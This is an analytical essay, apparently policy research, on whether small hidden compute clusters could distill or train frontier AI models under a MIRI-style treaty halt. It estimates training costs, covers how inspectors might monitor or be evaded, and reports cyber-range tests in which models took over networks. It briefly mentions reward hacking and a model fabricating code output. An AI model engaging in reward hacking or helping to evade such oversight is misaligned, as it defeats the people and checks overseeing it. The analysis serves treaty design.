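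Seven months later, *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reported results with a much larger size gap between teacher and student. An updated R1 with 671 billion parameters wrote all the answers to the programming problems in the students' training data, and the students then went through several stages of reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-parameter student scored 74.3 to the teacher's 74.8 on one version of LiveCodeBench, and 71.1 to 73.3 on a later version. A 14-billion-parameter student beat the teacher by a clear margin on every version. These results cover only programming and don't show that the larger student knows as much as R1 or writes as well.

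A student can also learn from several teachers with different strengths. Hugging Face says large developers now do this with their own models. Training one model by reinforcement learning in one field after another tends to erode what it learned earlier. To avoid this, DeepSeek trained a separate expert for each field and then distilled them all into one student for its V4 model. Nvidia used more than ten specialised teachers for Nemotron 3 Ultra. The teachers are usually the same size as the student and start from the same base model.

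Suppose one teacher scores 90 in programming and 60 in mathematics, and another scores 60 and 90. A student that keeps nine tenths of the better score in each field gets 81 in both. Its average is 81, compared with 75 for each teacher, but in each field it scores below the stronger teacher. An outsider could try this with models from competing companies. The result might have the best overall performance of any model while trailing some other model in every field. A treaty that forbids anyone to pass the capped frontier would need to specify whether such a model has passed it.

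*Learning beyond Teacher* (2026) describes a method meant to push a student past its teachers. In one version, the trainers compare the teacher with the same model before reinforcement learning, then move the student further in the direction the teacher changed. If the teacher's training had raised the probability of a useful step from 20% to 40%, they would train the student toward a probability above 40%. This improved on ordinary on-policy distillation in mathematics and programming for many combinations of student and teacher.

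Extra computation at inference can also raise a student's score. DeepSeek had its students answer each AIME 2024 question 64 times and took the most common answer. The 7-billion-parameter student rose from 55.5% to 83.3%, above R1's 79.8% for a single attempt. But the test has only 30 questions, so the difference is about one question. R1 also rose to 86.7% with the same voting method. The 70-billion-parameter student matched that score, and no student exceeded it. Voting also requires a model that is already fairly good. GPT-4o rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

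Tools can help a model more than voting does. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), Nvidia let a 30-billion-parameter model run Python code up to 100 times per problem. On competitive programming, it matched the strongest open models with more than 300 billion parameters, which either couldn't use Python this way or used it poorly. Such an advantage lasts only until the larger model gets the same tools, which owners of capped frontier models can add without any training.

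Specialisation plays a part in most of these results, including the newest. *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned* (2026) tests a variant of on-policy distillation called SD-OPD on a student with 8 billion parameters. Its teacher, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters, averaged 73.8% over six tests. The student averaged 65.7% with ordinary on-policy distillation, 67.0% with the method from *Learning beyond Teacher*, and 76.1% with SD-OPD. The SD-OPD student beat its teacher on four of the six tests, all of them mathematics competitions. The teacher's advantage was somewhat smaller than the sizes suggest, because it uses only about 3 billion of its parameters for any one token.

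The teachers in these experiments were not the best models of their day, and no student passed the world's strongest model, even in one field. The updated R1 was more than six months old when Nvidia's student beat it, and the Qwen3 teacher was more than a year old. The students' trainers could use methods that others had developed since, an advantage that a halt on research would gradually remove.

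### Where the ability comes from

If students can surpass their teachers through reinforcement learning, the teacher may not have mattered much. Some developers argue that distilled text mainly gives reinforcement learning a starting point. A model earns no reward until it solves a problem, so it needs some initial success. Text from a stronger model supplies this cheaply, but a company could also pay human experts to write out solutions, or let its model make many attempts and train it on the few that work. On this view, the hard part is building varied tasks with checkers that a model can't exploit, and copying a stronger model doesn't give a follower either one.

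The best evidence for this view is R1-Zero, which DeepSeek made before R1 by applying reinforcement learning to its large base model without any worked examples. The model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, nearly as high as R1's. DeepSeek's rivals have alleged that the company copied OpenAI's models. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees of their paper that R1 did not learn from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but the company has not published the training data.

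If these developers are right, Chinese companies would reach a halted frontier sooner than the AI Futures Project expects.

Small models seem to need a teacher more than large ones do. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and no distillation scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled student of the same size scored 72.6%. DeepSeek's early attempts at reinforcement learning on models with 7 and 16 billion parameters brought no meaningful improvement, although a later attempt succeeded with a 7-billion-parameter model built for mathematics. *Scale or Reason?* (2025) cites a much smaller gap in the same direction for a 24-billion-parameter model from the French company Mistral, which averaged 60.7 after distillation and 58.9 after reinforcement learning. A group with a few dozen chips would be training small models,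 so it would probably need a teacher more than DeepSeek did.

*Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*, a 2026 ICML paper, offers a way to reconcile these findings. It separates how often a model solves a problem on its first attempt from whether it can solve the problem at all, given many attempts. Reinforcement learning does more to improve first-attempt success, while distillation does more to expand the range of problems a model can solve.

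Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, test the same idea on eight base models. They trained each model on the same set of mathematics questions, once by distillation and once by reinforcement learning. In the distillation runs, seven models learned from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained by reinforcement learning, and the smallest learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter one. For five models with at most 3 billion parameters, they also tried distillation followed by reinforcement learning. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests, in percent.

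| Base model | Before training | Distillation | Reinforcement learning | Distillation, then reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 24.3 | 35.8 | 40.3 | 41.6 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 34.5 | 61.1 | 64.6 | 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.5 | 71.6 | 72.6 | 73.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.0 | 80.1 | 82.2 | – |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 65.2 | 84.7 | 79.3 | – |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.2 | 19.8 | 24.3 | 30.5 |
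| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.1 | 36.6 | 64.7 | – |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6 | 13.5 | 14.7 | 21.5 |

Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning beat distillation in seven of eight models. The exception often wrote Python code and then made up its output, a tendency that reinforcement learning strengthened and distillation removed. DeepSeek found that distillation did better at 32 billion parameters, probably because its students had a far better teacher and 800,000 examples, whereas Javaheri and colleagues used one answer per question from a teacher of modest size.

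Distillation followed by reinforcement learning worked best in all five cases where it was tested. For the three Qwen models, distilling first raised the final score by only 0.5 to 1.3 points over reinforcement learning alone, but for the Llama and Gemma models it added more than 6 points. Qwen models are known to respond unusually well to reinforcement learning, so the Llama and Gemma results may be a better guide to what a teacher contributes.

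To see why the combination works, Javaheri and colleagues had some of the models answer every question 256 times and calculated pass@k, the probability that a model gets a question right at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem once in 50 tries has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@128 of about 92%. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 more than distillation did, but distillation raised pass@k more when k was large. Distillation had enabled the models to solve new problems occasionally, and reinforcement learning could then train them to solve those problems regularly.

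*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reached a similar conclusion with 7-billion-parameter models. A model trained with reinforcement learning solved only problems that its base model could also solve when given many attempts. A student distilled from R1, built on the same base model, solved problems beyond that range.

There is a mathematical reason for the difference. Distillation minimises a distance between the student's probabilities and the teacher's that becomes very large if the student gives almost no probability to something the teacher often does. The student therefore spreads its probability over everything in the teacher's repertoire, including methods it can't yet carry out reliably. Javaheri and colleagues prove that a common form of reinforcement learning also amounts to imitating a teacher, but an imaginary one. This teacher's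 probability for an answer x is proportional to

exp(r(x) / β)

where r(x) is 1 if the checker accepts the answer and 0 if it doesn't, and β controls how much variety the training preserves. As β shrinks, the imaginary teacher gives only correct answers. The distance is also measured in the other direction, so the student can settle on a few methods that work and ignore the rest.

A teacher model limits what a student can learn through distillation, but not what it can learn through the reinforcement learning that follows. In that second stage, the limits are which answers the checker can verify and which answers the student can find through its own attempts. Distillation from the teacher widens the range of answers the student can find.

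A teacher can help a student without being able to solve the training problems itself. *Distilling the Shape of Uncertainty* (2026) paired two small students with teachers that had received extra reinforcement learning, and used on-policy distillation on problems that all of those teachers had failed. The students improved slightly more than they did on problems the teachers had solved. Teachers trained by the same recipe as the student didn't help even on problems they could solve. So students may be learning useful habits of reasoning from their teachers. But this applies mainly to copiers who hold the teacher's weights, because the method was on-policy distillation.

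### Where success can be checked

The effect of reinforcement learning depends heavily on the checker. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero only for answers that a program could verify and for correct formatting. The model became very good at mathematics but scored only 24.7% on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. DeepSeek-V3, trained more conventionally from the same base model, scored 70.0%.

DeepSeek had to use ratings from other models to make R1 more helpful. It used these ratings only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because training on them for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to get high ratings without doing the task better. DeepSeek found that ratings from models worked well for short, well-defined answers but poorly for open-ended writing.

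A group that can only distill will probably stay below its best teacher in most fields, and a small student will probably stay well below it. A group that can also run reinforcement learning may surpass its teacher in mathematics and programming. The same is probably true of breaking into computers, because a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. The group could also repeat the process. DeepSeek ran three cycles of training a model on worked examples, improving it by reinforcement learning, and using the improved model to write better examples for the next cycle. A group that does this no longer depends on its original teacher after the first cycle.

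Copying alone can't make a student better than its teacher, but developers who copy a model can also train the copy further with reinforcement learning, so the student may still overtake its teacher. The MIRI draft partly addresses this by counting reinforcement learning towards its limit on post-training, although inspectors can enforce that limit only on clusters they know about.

AI research, the field that matters most for a treaty against superintelligence, falls between the two kinds of field. A program can check whether a new training method lowers a model's loss, so a student could practise finding such methods. But each check requires a training run, so practice takes far more compute than in mathematics, and no program can yet check whether a line of research was worth pursuing.

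## What a small hidden cluster can train under the caps

The MIRI draft lets clusters of up to 16 H100-equivalents go undeclared, so it is reasonable to assume that copiers could have at least that many, though some hidden groups would illegally own more. Whether copiers can train anything worthwhile depends on how many operations the chips perform in a day and how many each kind of training needs.

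### Distilling takes days, pretraining takes years

Scher and colleagues assume that the chips calculate with 8-bit numbers and reach half their peak speed. They call these assumptions realistic but optimistic. Chips process 8-bit numbers twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones, but with less precision. Under these assumptions, each H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, and 16 of them perform about 1.4×10^21 a day. At that speed the cluster reaches 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days, 10^23 in 73 days and 10^24 in two years.

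Engineers estimate the cost of a training run with a simple rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For each token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen student. According to *DeepSeek-R1*, the company trained it on 800,000 examples for two or three passes, allowing up to 32,768 tokens per example. If the average example had 10,000 tokens and the student went through them twice, it trained on 16 billion tokens. That requires 6 × 32 billion × 16 billion, or about 3×10^21 FLOP, which takes 16 H100s a little over two days.

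The average example length is an assumption and is probably too high. Epoch AI's figure of about 4 billion tokens for this kind of distillation implies an average of 5,000 tokens per example, which would halve the compute. If every example had been as long as DeepSeek allowed, the run would have taken about a week.

Pretraining the student's base model took far more compute than the distillation. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, more than a thousand times as many as were used in distillation. By the same rule, pretraining the 32-billion-parameter version took about 3.5×10^24 FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost seven years. Training DeepSeek-V3, which took 3×10^24 FLOP, would take them six years.

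Reinforcement learning, the main way for students to overtake their teachers, falls between the two. In training R1-Zero, DeepSeek had the model write 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million answers. If the 32-billion-parameter student wrote as many, again of 10,000 tokens each, the total would be about 1.4×10^22 FLOP, because writing a token takes two operations per parameter and learning from it takes six. That is about ten days of computing on the cluster. The real time would be longer, because chips that generate text spend much of their time waiting for data from memory.

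| Training of a 32-billion-parameter model | Tokens | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distillation, two passes, 5,000 tokens per answer | 8 billion | 1.5×10^21 | 1.1 days |
| Distillation, two passes, 10,000 tokens per answer | 16 billion | 3.1×10^21 | 2.2 days |
| Distillation, two passes, 32,768 tokens per answer | 52 billion | 1.0×10^22 | 7.4 days |
| Reinforcement learning on the scale of R1-Zero | 53 billion | 1.4×10^22 | 10 days or more |
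| Pretraining the base | 18 trillion | 3.5×10^24 | 6.9 years |

*Glasseek* (2026) reports measured training times for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. The team trained it as a search agent, first on worked examples, which took about 15 hours on 16 chips, and then by reinforcement learning, which took about 48 hours on 32 chips. If the second stage took twice as long on half as many chips, 16 chips could complete both stages in under five days. The team doesn't say which chips it used, but the times are consistent with the estimates above.

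Memory may restrict a hidden group more than time does. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the program also stores the planned adjustment to each parameter and a record of earlier ones. The 32-billion-parameter student therefore needs about 500 gigabytes, and 16 H100s have 1,280. The largest model they could train this way would have about 80 billion parameters, whereas Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Larger students are still possible with methods that use less memory by changing only a small part of the model. But most models trained on such a cluster would be small, and small students lose much of their teacher's knowledge.

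### Which limits reach a copier

A group with 16 chips can't train a new base model fast enough to be useful, but it can adapt an existing one within days. Developers have already published many base models, and the MIRI draft includes several measures aimed at people who build on them.

The most important rule is that further training of a pre-treaty model counts as post-training, so the owner of an old base can't continue pretraining it with more than 10^23 FLOP. For the Qwen base, this limit is about 3% of the compute Alibaba had already used to train it, which is probably too little for more pretraining to improve the base much. But it is more than 30 times what the distillation in the example needs.

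That distillation also stays below 10^22 FLOP, so a group that copied R1 this way wouldn't need permission or have to hide, unless it wanted to go further or did research the treaty forbids.

A training run on an undeclared cluster of 16 chips would need approval after a week and would break the post-training limit after 73 days, but with no inspectors watching, the group running it could carry on. Only the limit of 10^24 would constrain the group much in practice, because the cluster would take two years to reach it. Scher and colleagues chose the cluster size partly for this reason, and they also thought such a long run would be impractical.

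The draft's limits apply to each training run, and the articles on training don't specify whether successive runs on the same model count toward one total. If each run counts separately, a developer could exceed the post-training limit over several runs without breaking the rule. A treaty could prevent this by counting all the training a model has received since the halt, including any training of the earlier versions it descends from.

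Several small clusters could also work together. If ten clusters of 16 H100s worked together without losing speed, they would pretrain the Qwen base in about eight months instead of seven years. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warned in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that sites with around 5,000 chips each might carry out a large run together, and that inspectors might therefore have to monitor fairly small data centres.

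The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same job or are linked by connections faster than those outside data centres. It also restricts research on training across scattered sites. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists further measures in case such training improves anyway. Governments could lower the size or memory allowed in unmonitored clusters, ask internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, or have intelligence agencies search directly for the training operations. A lower size limit would make enforcement more intrusive, and a competent group might disguise its traffic.

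### How quickly better methods close the gap

All of these times assume today's methods. If training becomes more efficient, 16 chips can do more without anyone adding hardware, and a run of 10^22 FLOP may eventually produce what now takes 10^24. The time this takes depends on the annual rate of improvement, r:

years to close the hundredfold gap = ln 100 / ln r

Researchers disagree widely about r. The threefold rate that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, which covered models from 2012 to 2023 and counted only improvements in pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of about tenfold when post-training is included, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold.

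*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives the highest of the main estimates. For each of several levels of ability, Scher found the smallest training run that had reached it by each date between 2023 and 2025, then measured how fast that minimum fell. The weighted average was a 57-fold drop per year, and the median was 16-fold. As a check, he compared two Qwen models released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one was better and was trained with roughly a tenth of the computation.

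The table applies the formula to four rates. The third column gives the time until 16 H100s could train a base model as good as Qwen's in one year instead of seven. The last column gives the time until one H100 could do what 16 do now.

| Improvement per year | 10^22 FLOP does the work of 10^24 | 16 H100s can train the base in a year | One H100 does the work of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 21 months | 2.5 years |
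| 10-fold | 2 years | 10 months | 14 months |
| 20-fold | 18 months | 8 months | 11 months |
| 60-fold | 14 months | 6 months | 8 months |

Even the slowest rate would be a problem for a halt meant to last decades. The draft allows the treaty's technical body to lower the training limits and the permitted cluster size immediately when delay would be dangerous, although a change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China approve it. But a lower training limit does little about clusters nobody has found, and a lower cluster limit would require inspectors to find and track ever smaller sets of chips, down to single H100s after two and a half years at the threefold rate.

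But the 60-fold figure is a poor forecast. Scher's results for individual levels ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year, which led one critic to call the method unreliable. Removing two models that used unusually large amounts of computation lowered the average to 44-fold but left the median unchanged. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports a similarly wide spread from the same kind of measurement. Scher expected about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% range of 2- to 200-fold.

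Progress may also be slower during a halt. Scher set out to measure how fast followers catch up, so his figure includes the compute savings from distillation and from text written by stronger models. Those savings can't keep growing in the same way once stronger models stop appearing. The rates for pretraining alone are a better guide to how soon a hidden cluster could build a new base model, but they may also be too high for a halt, because they come from years when thousands of researchers were free to look for improvements.

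### Whether progress needs large computers

A ban on large training runs might slow the search for better methods. Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by training language models with older and newer designs and comparing how much computation each needed. The advantage of the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, grew with the size of the run: it needed about a sixth as much computation as its predecessor at 10^15 FLOP and about a twenty-sixth at 3×10^16. Extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP implies a more than 20,000-fold reduction in computation for a modern transformer.

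The paper concludes that two changes could account for most of the progress from 2017 to 2023: the switch to the transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. Most of the other innovations tested gave small compute savings at every scale. On this view, much of the seemingly steady progress came from companies building larger models, which increased the gains from a few discoveries.

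If that is right, a halt would remove much of what caused past progress. A hidden group would still benefit from the transformer, because everyone already knows about it. But the group would struggle to find the next such method, whose advantage might barely show in a small experiment. The evidence is thin, however, because none of the experiments used more than 10^18 FLOP, and the figure for 10^23 is extrapolated from them by a factor of 100,000.

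Epoch AI also thinks that better data may explain most of the recent progress. Developers now filter and rewrite their training text much more carefully than they did in 2019, and add examples of the tasks they care about. Nobody has established how much of this work requires large computers. A hidden group could prepare better data on a small cluster, especially if it had a capable model to write it. Better data would help with distillation as much as with pretraining.

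Research on algorithms doesn't always need much hardware either. An earlier study by Barnett found that developers had made about half of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or about 10^21 FLOP in total. A cluster of 16 H100s performs that many operations in 18 hours. The study counted innovations, however, and the half that needed more computation may have mattered more. People in the industry also say that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group that couldn't run large tests would waste effort on ideas that don't scale.

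A hidden group could therefore make some progress, though probably much less than the industry makes now. But Barnett thinks any halt longer than a few months would require some limits on research, and considers algorithmic progress almost impossible to reverse. Governments can't make people forget a training method, though they can in principle collect chips that have spread too widely. A single discovery can also use up years of margin at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of progress at the threefold rate.

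### How inspectors would check research

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms governments could use to check whether others are obeying such restrictions. Twelve concern organisations that have declared themselves, such as today's AI companies. Inspectors could have a program review the companies' code, place full-time auditors in their offices, and require researchers to register experiments in advance. Five more concern the use of declared chips. These 17 mechanisms would reveal little about a group that has declared neither itself nor its hardware.

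Code inspections could still hinder a hidden laboratory that invents a better method and wants to try it on a large computer. Nearly all large computers would be under inspection under the treaty, and inspectors who review the code for each sizeable run could notice a method that nobody had published before the halt. The MIRI draft's list of approved techniques would keep new methods off large clusters in this way, but it would not affect a laboratory that uses only its own chips.

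Scher considers whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work the most promising ways to find the laboratory itself. The US Securities and Exchange Commission has paid informants more than $2 billion since 2010, with each award usually 10 to 30% of the penalties collected. A treaty could offer similar rewards, along with asylum for informants and their families. Inspectors could also interview researchers and demand short-notice access to suspicious sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a right to short-notice inspections, but no member has ever used it.

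These methods target people because nobody has a reliable way to find every cluster of 8 or so chips. There are fairly few people to watch. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at about 5,000, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the frontier. Tens of thousands more have relevant skills. Most would presumably stop if the work became a crime, and Scher informally guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its former level.

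Even the upper end of that range would make a large difference. Suppose that methods now improve tenfold a year and that effort falls to 10%. If progress, measured by growth in the logarithm of efficiency, fell in proportion to effort, methods would improve by about 26% a year, and the hundredfold gap would take 20 years to close instead of two. Progress may slow by less than this, because the remaining researchers could concentrate on the most promising ideas. If it fell only with the square root of effort, the gap would close in a little over six years.

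Those figures depend on people doing the research. Scher expects AI systems to do a substantial share of it, perhaps all, by the time any agreement takes effect. A hidden group that had such a system would no longer need to recruit experts who might report it. Interviews and rewards would then be much less useful, and the number of undeclared chips would matter more.

### Where to set the limits

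Some critics think the limit of 16 chips is much too strict. The largest training runs known in 2025 took about 5×10^26 FLOP. Sixteen H100s using 16-bit numbers at half their peak speed would need about 2,000 years for a run of that size. The critics argue that models trained at this scale have not caused a catastrophe, so a treaty could safely allow clusters of 64 H100s. Even with methods ten times as efficient as today's, a cluster of that size would need about 50 years to match the largest runs.

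MIRI replies that its ban starts from a different number, 10^24 FLOP. That is one five-hundredth of the largest runs, and MIRI chose it because models close to the frontier had needed only a few times that amount. Using 8-bit numbers, 64 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in six months and could pretrain the Qwen base in 21 months. The critics also allow for only one tenfold improvement, while Epoch AI's best guess implies two such improvements within two years. After that, 64 chips could match the largest runs of 2025 by training for about two and a half years.

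The opposite objection is that very low limits are unenforceable. It might be possible to train a superintelligence with 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in a little over a day. No government could prevent that by counting chips, so a plan for avoiding superintelligence shouldn't rely on enforcing such a limit.

MIRI's researchers accept that their thresholds are a bet that 10^24 FLOP is too little for superintelligence with the methods that exist at the halt, and that 10^22 FLOP is too little even with any methods people discover illegally afterwards. Nobody knows how much computation would be enough, and they see this as a reason for caution. If 10^20 FLOP were enough, the chip limits would fail, and the treaty would depend entirely on nobody discovering the method.

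Scher and colleagues took enforcement into account when they chose the cluster size. They think inspectors could easily find data centres with 100,000 chips and probably those with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By their estimate, a limit of 16 chips is already hard to enforce, and they chose it partly because a lower limit would be harder still. It also spares nearly all private owners. The caps face a political difficulty as well, since current laws set much higher compute thresholds. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10^25 FLOP, and California's law on frontier models begins at 10^26, but neither bans training above its threshold.

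Whether the limit is 16 or 64 chips matters a great deal for training new base models, and would matter more as methods improved, but it matters much less for distillation. Scher and colleagues say the limit might eventually have to fall to 8 H100-equivalents, but eight H100s have enough memory to train the 32-billion-parameter student and could distil R1 into it in four and a half days.

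## Whether the capabilities frozen at the halt are already dangerous

A halt keeps distilled copies from surpassing the capped frontier, but it doesn't lower that frontier. If the best models on the day of the halt can already help somebody make a pathogen or secretly build a better AI, a copy that comes close to them may be able to do the same. Someone who raises this objection can accept that distilled models stay weaker than the models they copy and still refuse to tolerate hidden distillation, because the disagreement is about what a model just below the frontier can do.

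### Absolute and relative harms

Some harms depend on an absolute level of skill. Making a known pathogen requires specific laboratory steps, which don't get harder when better AI models appear elsewhere. A model that could guide a novice through them would be dangerous even if many better models existed. Other harms depend on having an advantage over someone else. A hacker can exploit a software flaw only until the owner repairs it, and an army benefits from a better planning tool mainly while its enemy lacks one.

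An absolute harm becomes possible when a copied model reaches a fixed level of capability. Copiers can approach the capped frontier but not pass it, so the halt prevents the harm if the frontier is below that level and only delays it if the frontier is above. A relative harm becomes possible when the copied model's lead over the models that defenders or rivals use reaches some threshold. Defenders can use frontier models from the first day of a halt. If they do, copies never get ahead of them, and the harm can occur only if attackers can win with a model no better than the defenders have.

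The AI capabilities frozen at the halt may already be dangerous in cybersecurity. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports a warning from Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. Attackers lose little if their AI agent crashes a stranger's server, while a company that lets an agent change its own systems risks breaking them. But Martin also notes that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates for months, and that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks.

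Most real harms are partly absolute and partly relative. A pathogen kills fewer people where vaccines are ready, so its harm is partly relative. Hacking skills that fail against a bank may still work against a small hospital that never installs updates. For such victims d hardly changes, so hacking is close to an absolute harm, whatever better-protected organisations do with the delay.

### When a model counts as catastrophically dangerous

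In *The Closing Window*, Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it meets any of four conditions:

1. It can cause catastrophic harm directly.
2. It can substantially help to develop another model that can.
3. Someone could modify it so that it could cause such harm.
4. Someone could modify it so that it could help to develop such a model.

The last two conditions make the definition much broader, especially for open-weight models. A model that contains extensive knowledge about pathogens but is trained to refuse questions about them could meet the third condition, because anyone with the weights may be able to remove the refusals with further training.

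Barnett doesn't specify how much modification counts. Without some limit, nearly every large model would count as catastrophically dangerous, since a company with a big enough data centre could build something far better from it. Under a treaty, it would make sense to count only modifications that a hidden group could make. With sixteen H100s, a group could distil a 32-billion-parameter student in days and give it extensive reinforcement learning in a few weeks. By that standard, a published model is catastrophically dangerous if a few weeks of training on such a cluster would make it so.

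The regime Barnett describes, which is based on the MIRI draft, lets people keep running existing models because "these systems are not catastrophically dangerous". The permission lapses if that stops being true. According to Barnett, a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. Inspectors can look for the large clusters, but once a dangerous model existed, they would also need to know what people were running on the small ones. They could try to detect forbidden work, such as developing biological weapons, or check that chips ran only approved models. Barnett thinks this could be prohibitively difficult and that governments would do far better to prevent anyone from training such a model.

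A treaty that tolerates hidden distillation relies on the same condition. If no teacher meets the definition, a student that stays below its teacher in every respect won't meet it either. If a teacher does meet it, whether the student does too depends on which skills the student keeps.

### What MIRI assumed

When the Machine Intelligence Research Institute explained its compute limits, it said the frontier models of the time were not "yet dangerous in the relevant sense", mainly meaning that nobody could use them to reach superintelligence. Its researchers hoped that the dangerous level was above the best existing models, but they didn't know how far above.

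They also gave reasons to think it might be close. AI companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would substantially help novices who wanted biological or chemical weapons. Anecdotes suggested that AI was already speeding up AI development inside the companies, and OpenAI had announced plans for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

Scher and colleagues likewise thought the treaty would be technically sufficient "if implemented today", but warned that advances in AI could weaken it. They wanted the halt to come before AI could automate AI research, which the experts they cited expected between 2028 and 2033, going by median forecasts. MIRI's researchers imagined a treaty taking effect one to two years after they wrote. That period is now beginning, and the models have changed a great deal since.

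### Breaking into networks

The evidence of danger is strongest for hacking. On 1 December 2026, Britain's AISI published results from Zero Energy, its hardest cyber range, a simulated network built for a model to attack. AISI's earlier ranges had each contained a deliberate weakness. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (AISI, 2026), Zero Energy was meant to test whether a model could find and exploit a route into a company network without a planted weakness. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months on the range, built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and had the NCSC review the design.

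AISI tested three OpenAI models.

| Model | Completed runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a much easier range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. AISI calls the change since then a rapid advance.

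AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results show what the models can do rather than what a customer can get them to do. The network had no active defenders, whereas a real company's security team would have had 15 hours to notice the median attack. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access than AISI had intended.

OpenAI labels a model "Critical" if, without human help, it can either find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working attacks on them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when told only the goal. According to Constantin, AISI thinks its results support OpenAI's view that both Astra models meet this threshold. The definition describes an absolute level of skill, but what counts as a hardened system changes over time, so a model frozen by a halt could drop below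 the threshold as defences improve.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports more mixed results from tests on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenge in the top category, Elite.

Criminals have done a lot of damage with weaker models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes hacking operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The attackers used Claude's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and Anthropic found no hacking with its more capable Fable and Mythos models. Lone operators ran campaigns against many victims, which a year earlier would have required a skilled team. In one case, criminals collected over 2,100 sets of login tokens from more than 40 organisations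 in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. A Russian espionage group used agents to rewrite its malware whenever a security product detected it. A student model would not need to match the capped frontier to help with such attacks, although none of these cases was a catastrophe in Barnett's sense.

### Whether a student keeps the hacking skill

The nearest thing to a test of copies is *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an evaluation of the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The two institutes ran the model on The Last Ones, which has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, and on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The most serious result on ExploitBench is arbitrary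 code execution, which lets an attacker take control of the target. The Decoder gives the corresponding result for GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model at hacking before Kimi K3.

| Model | Average step reached on The Last Ones | Runs that completed it | Flaws that led to arbitrary code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 of 32 | – | 0 of 41 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 of 32 | 1 of 10 | 0 of 41 |
| Most capable US models | 28.5 of 32 | 6 of 10 and 7 of 10 | 20 of 41 on average |

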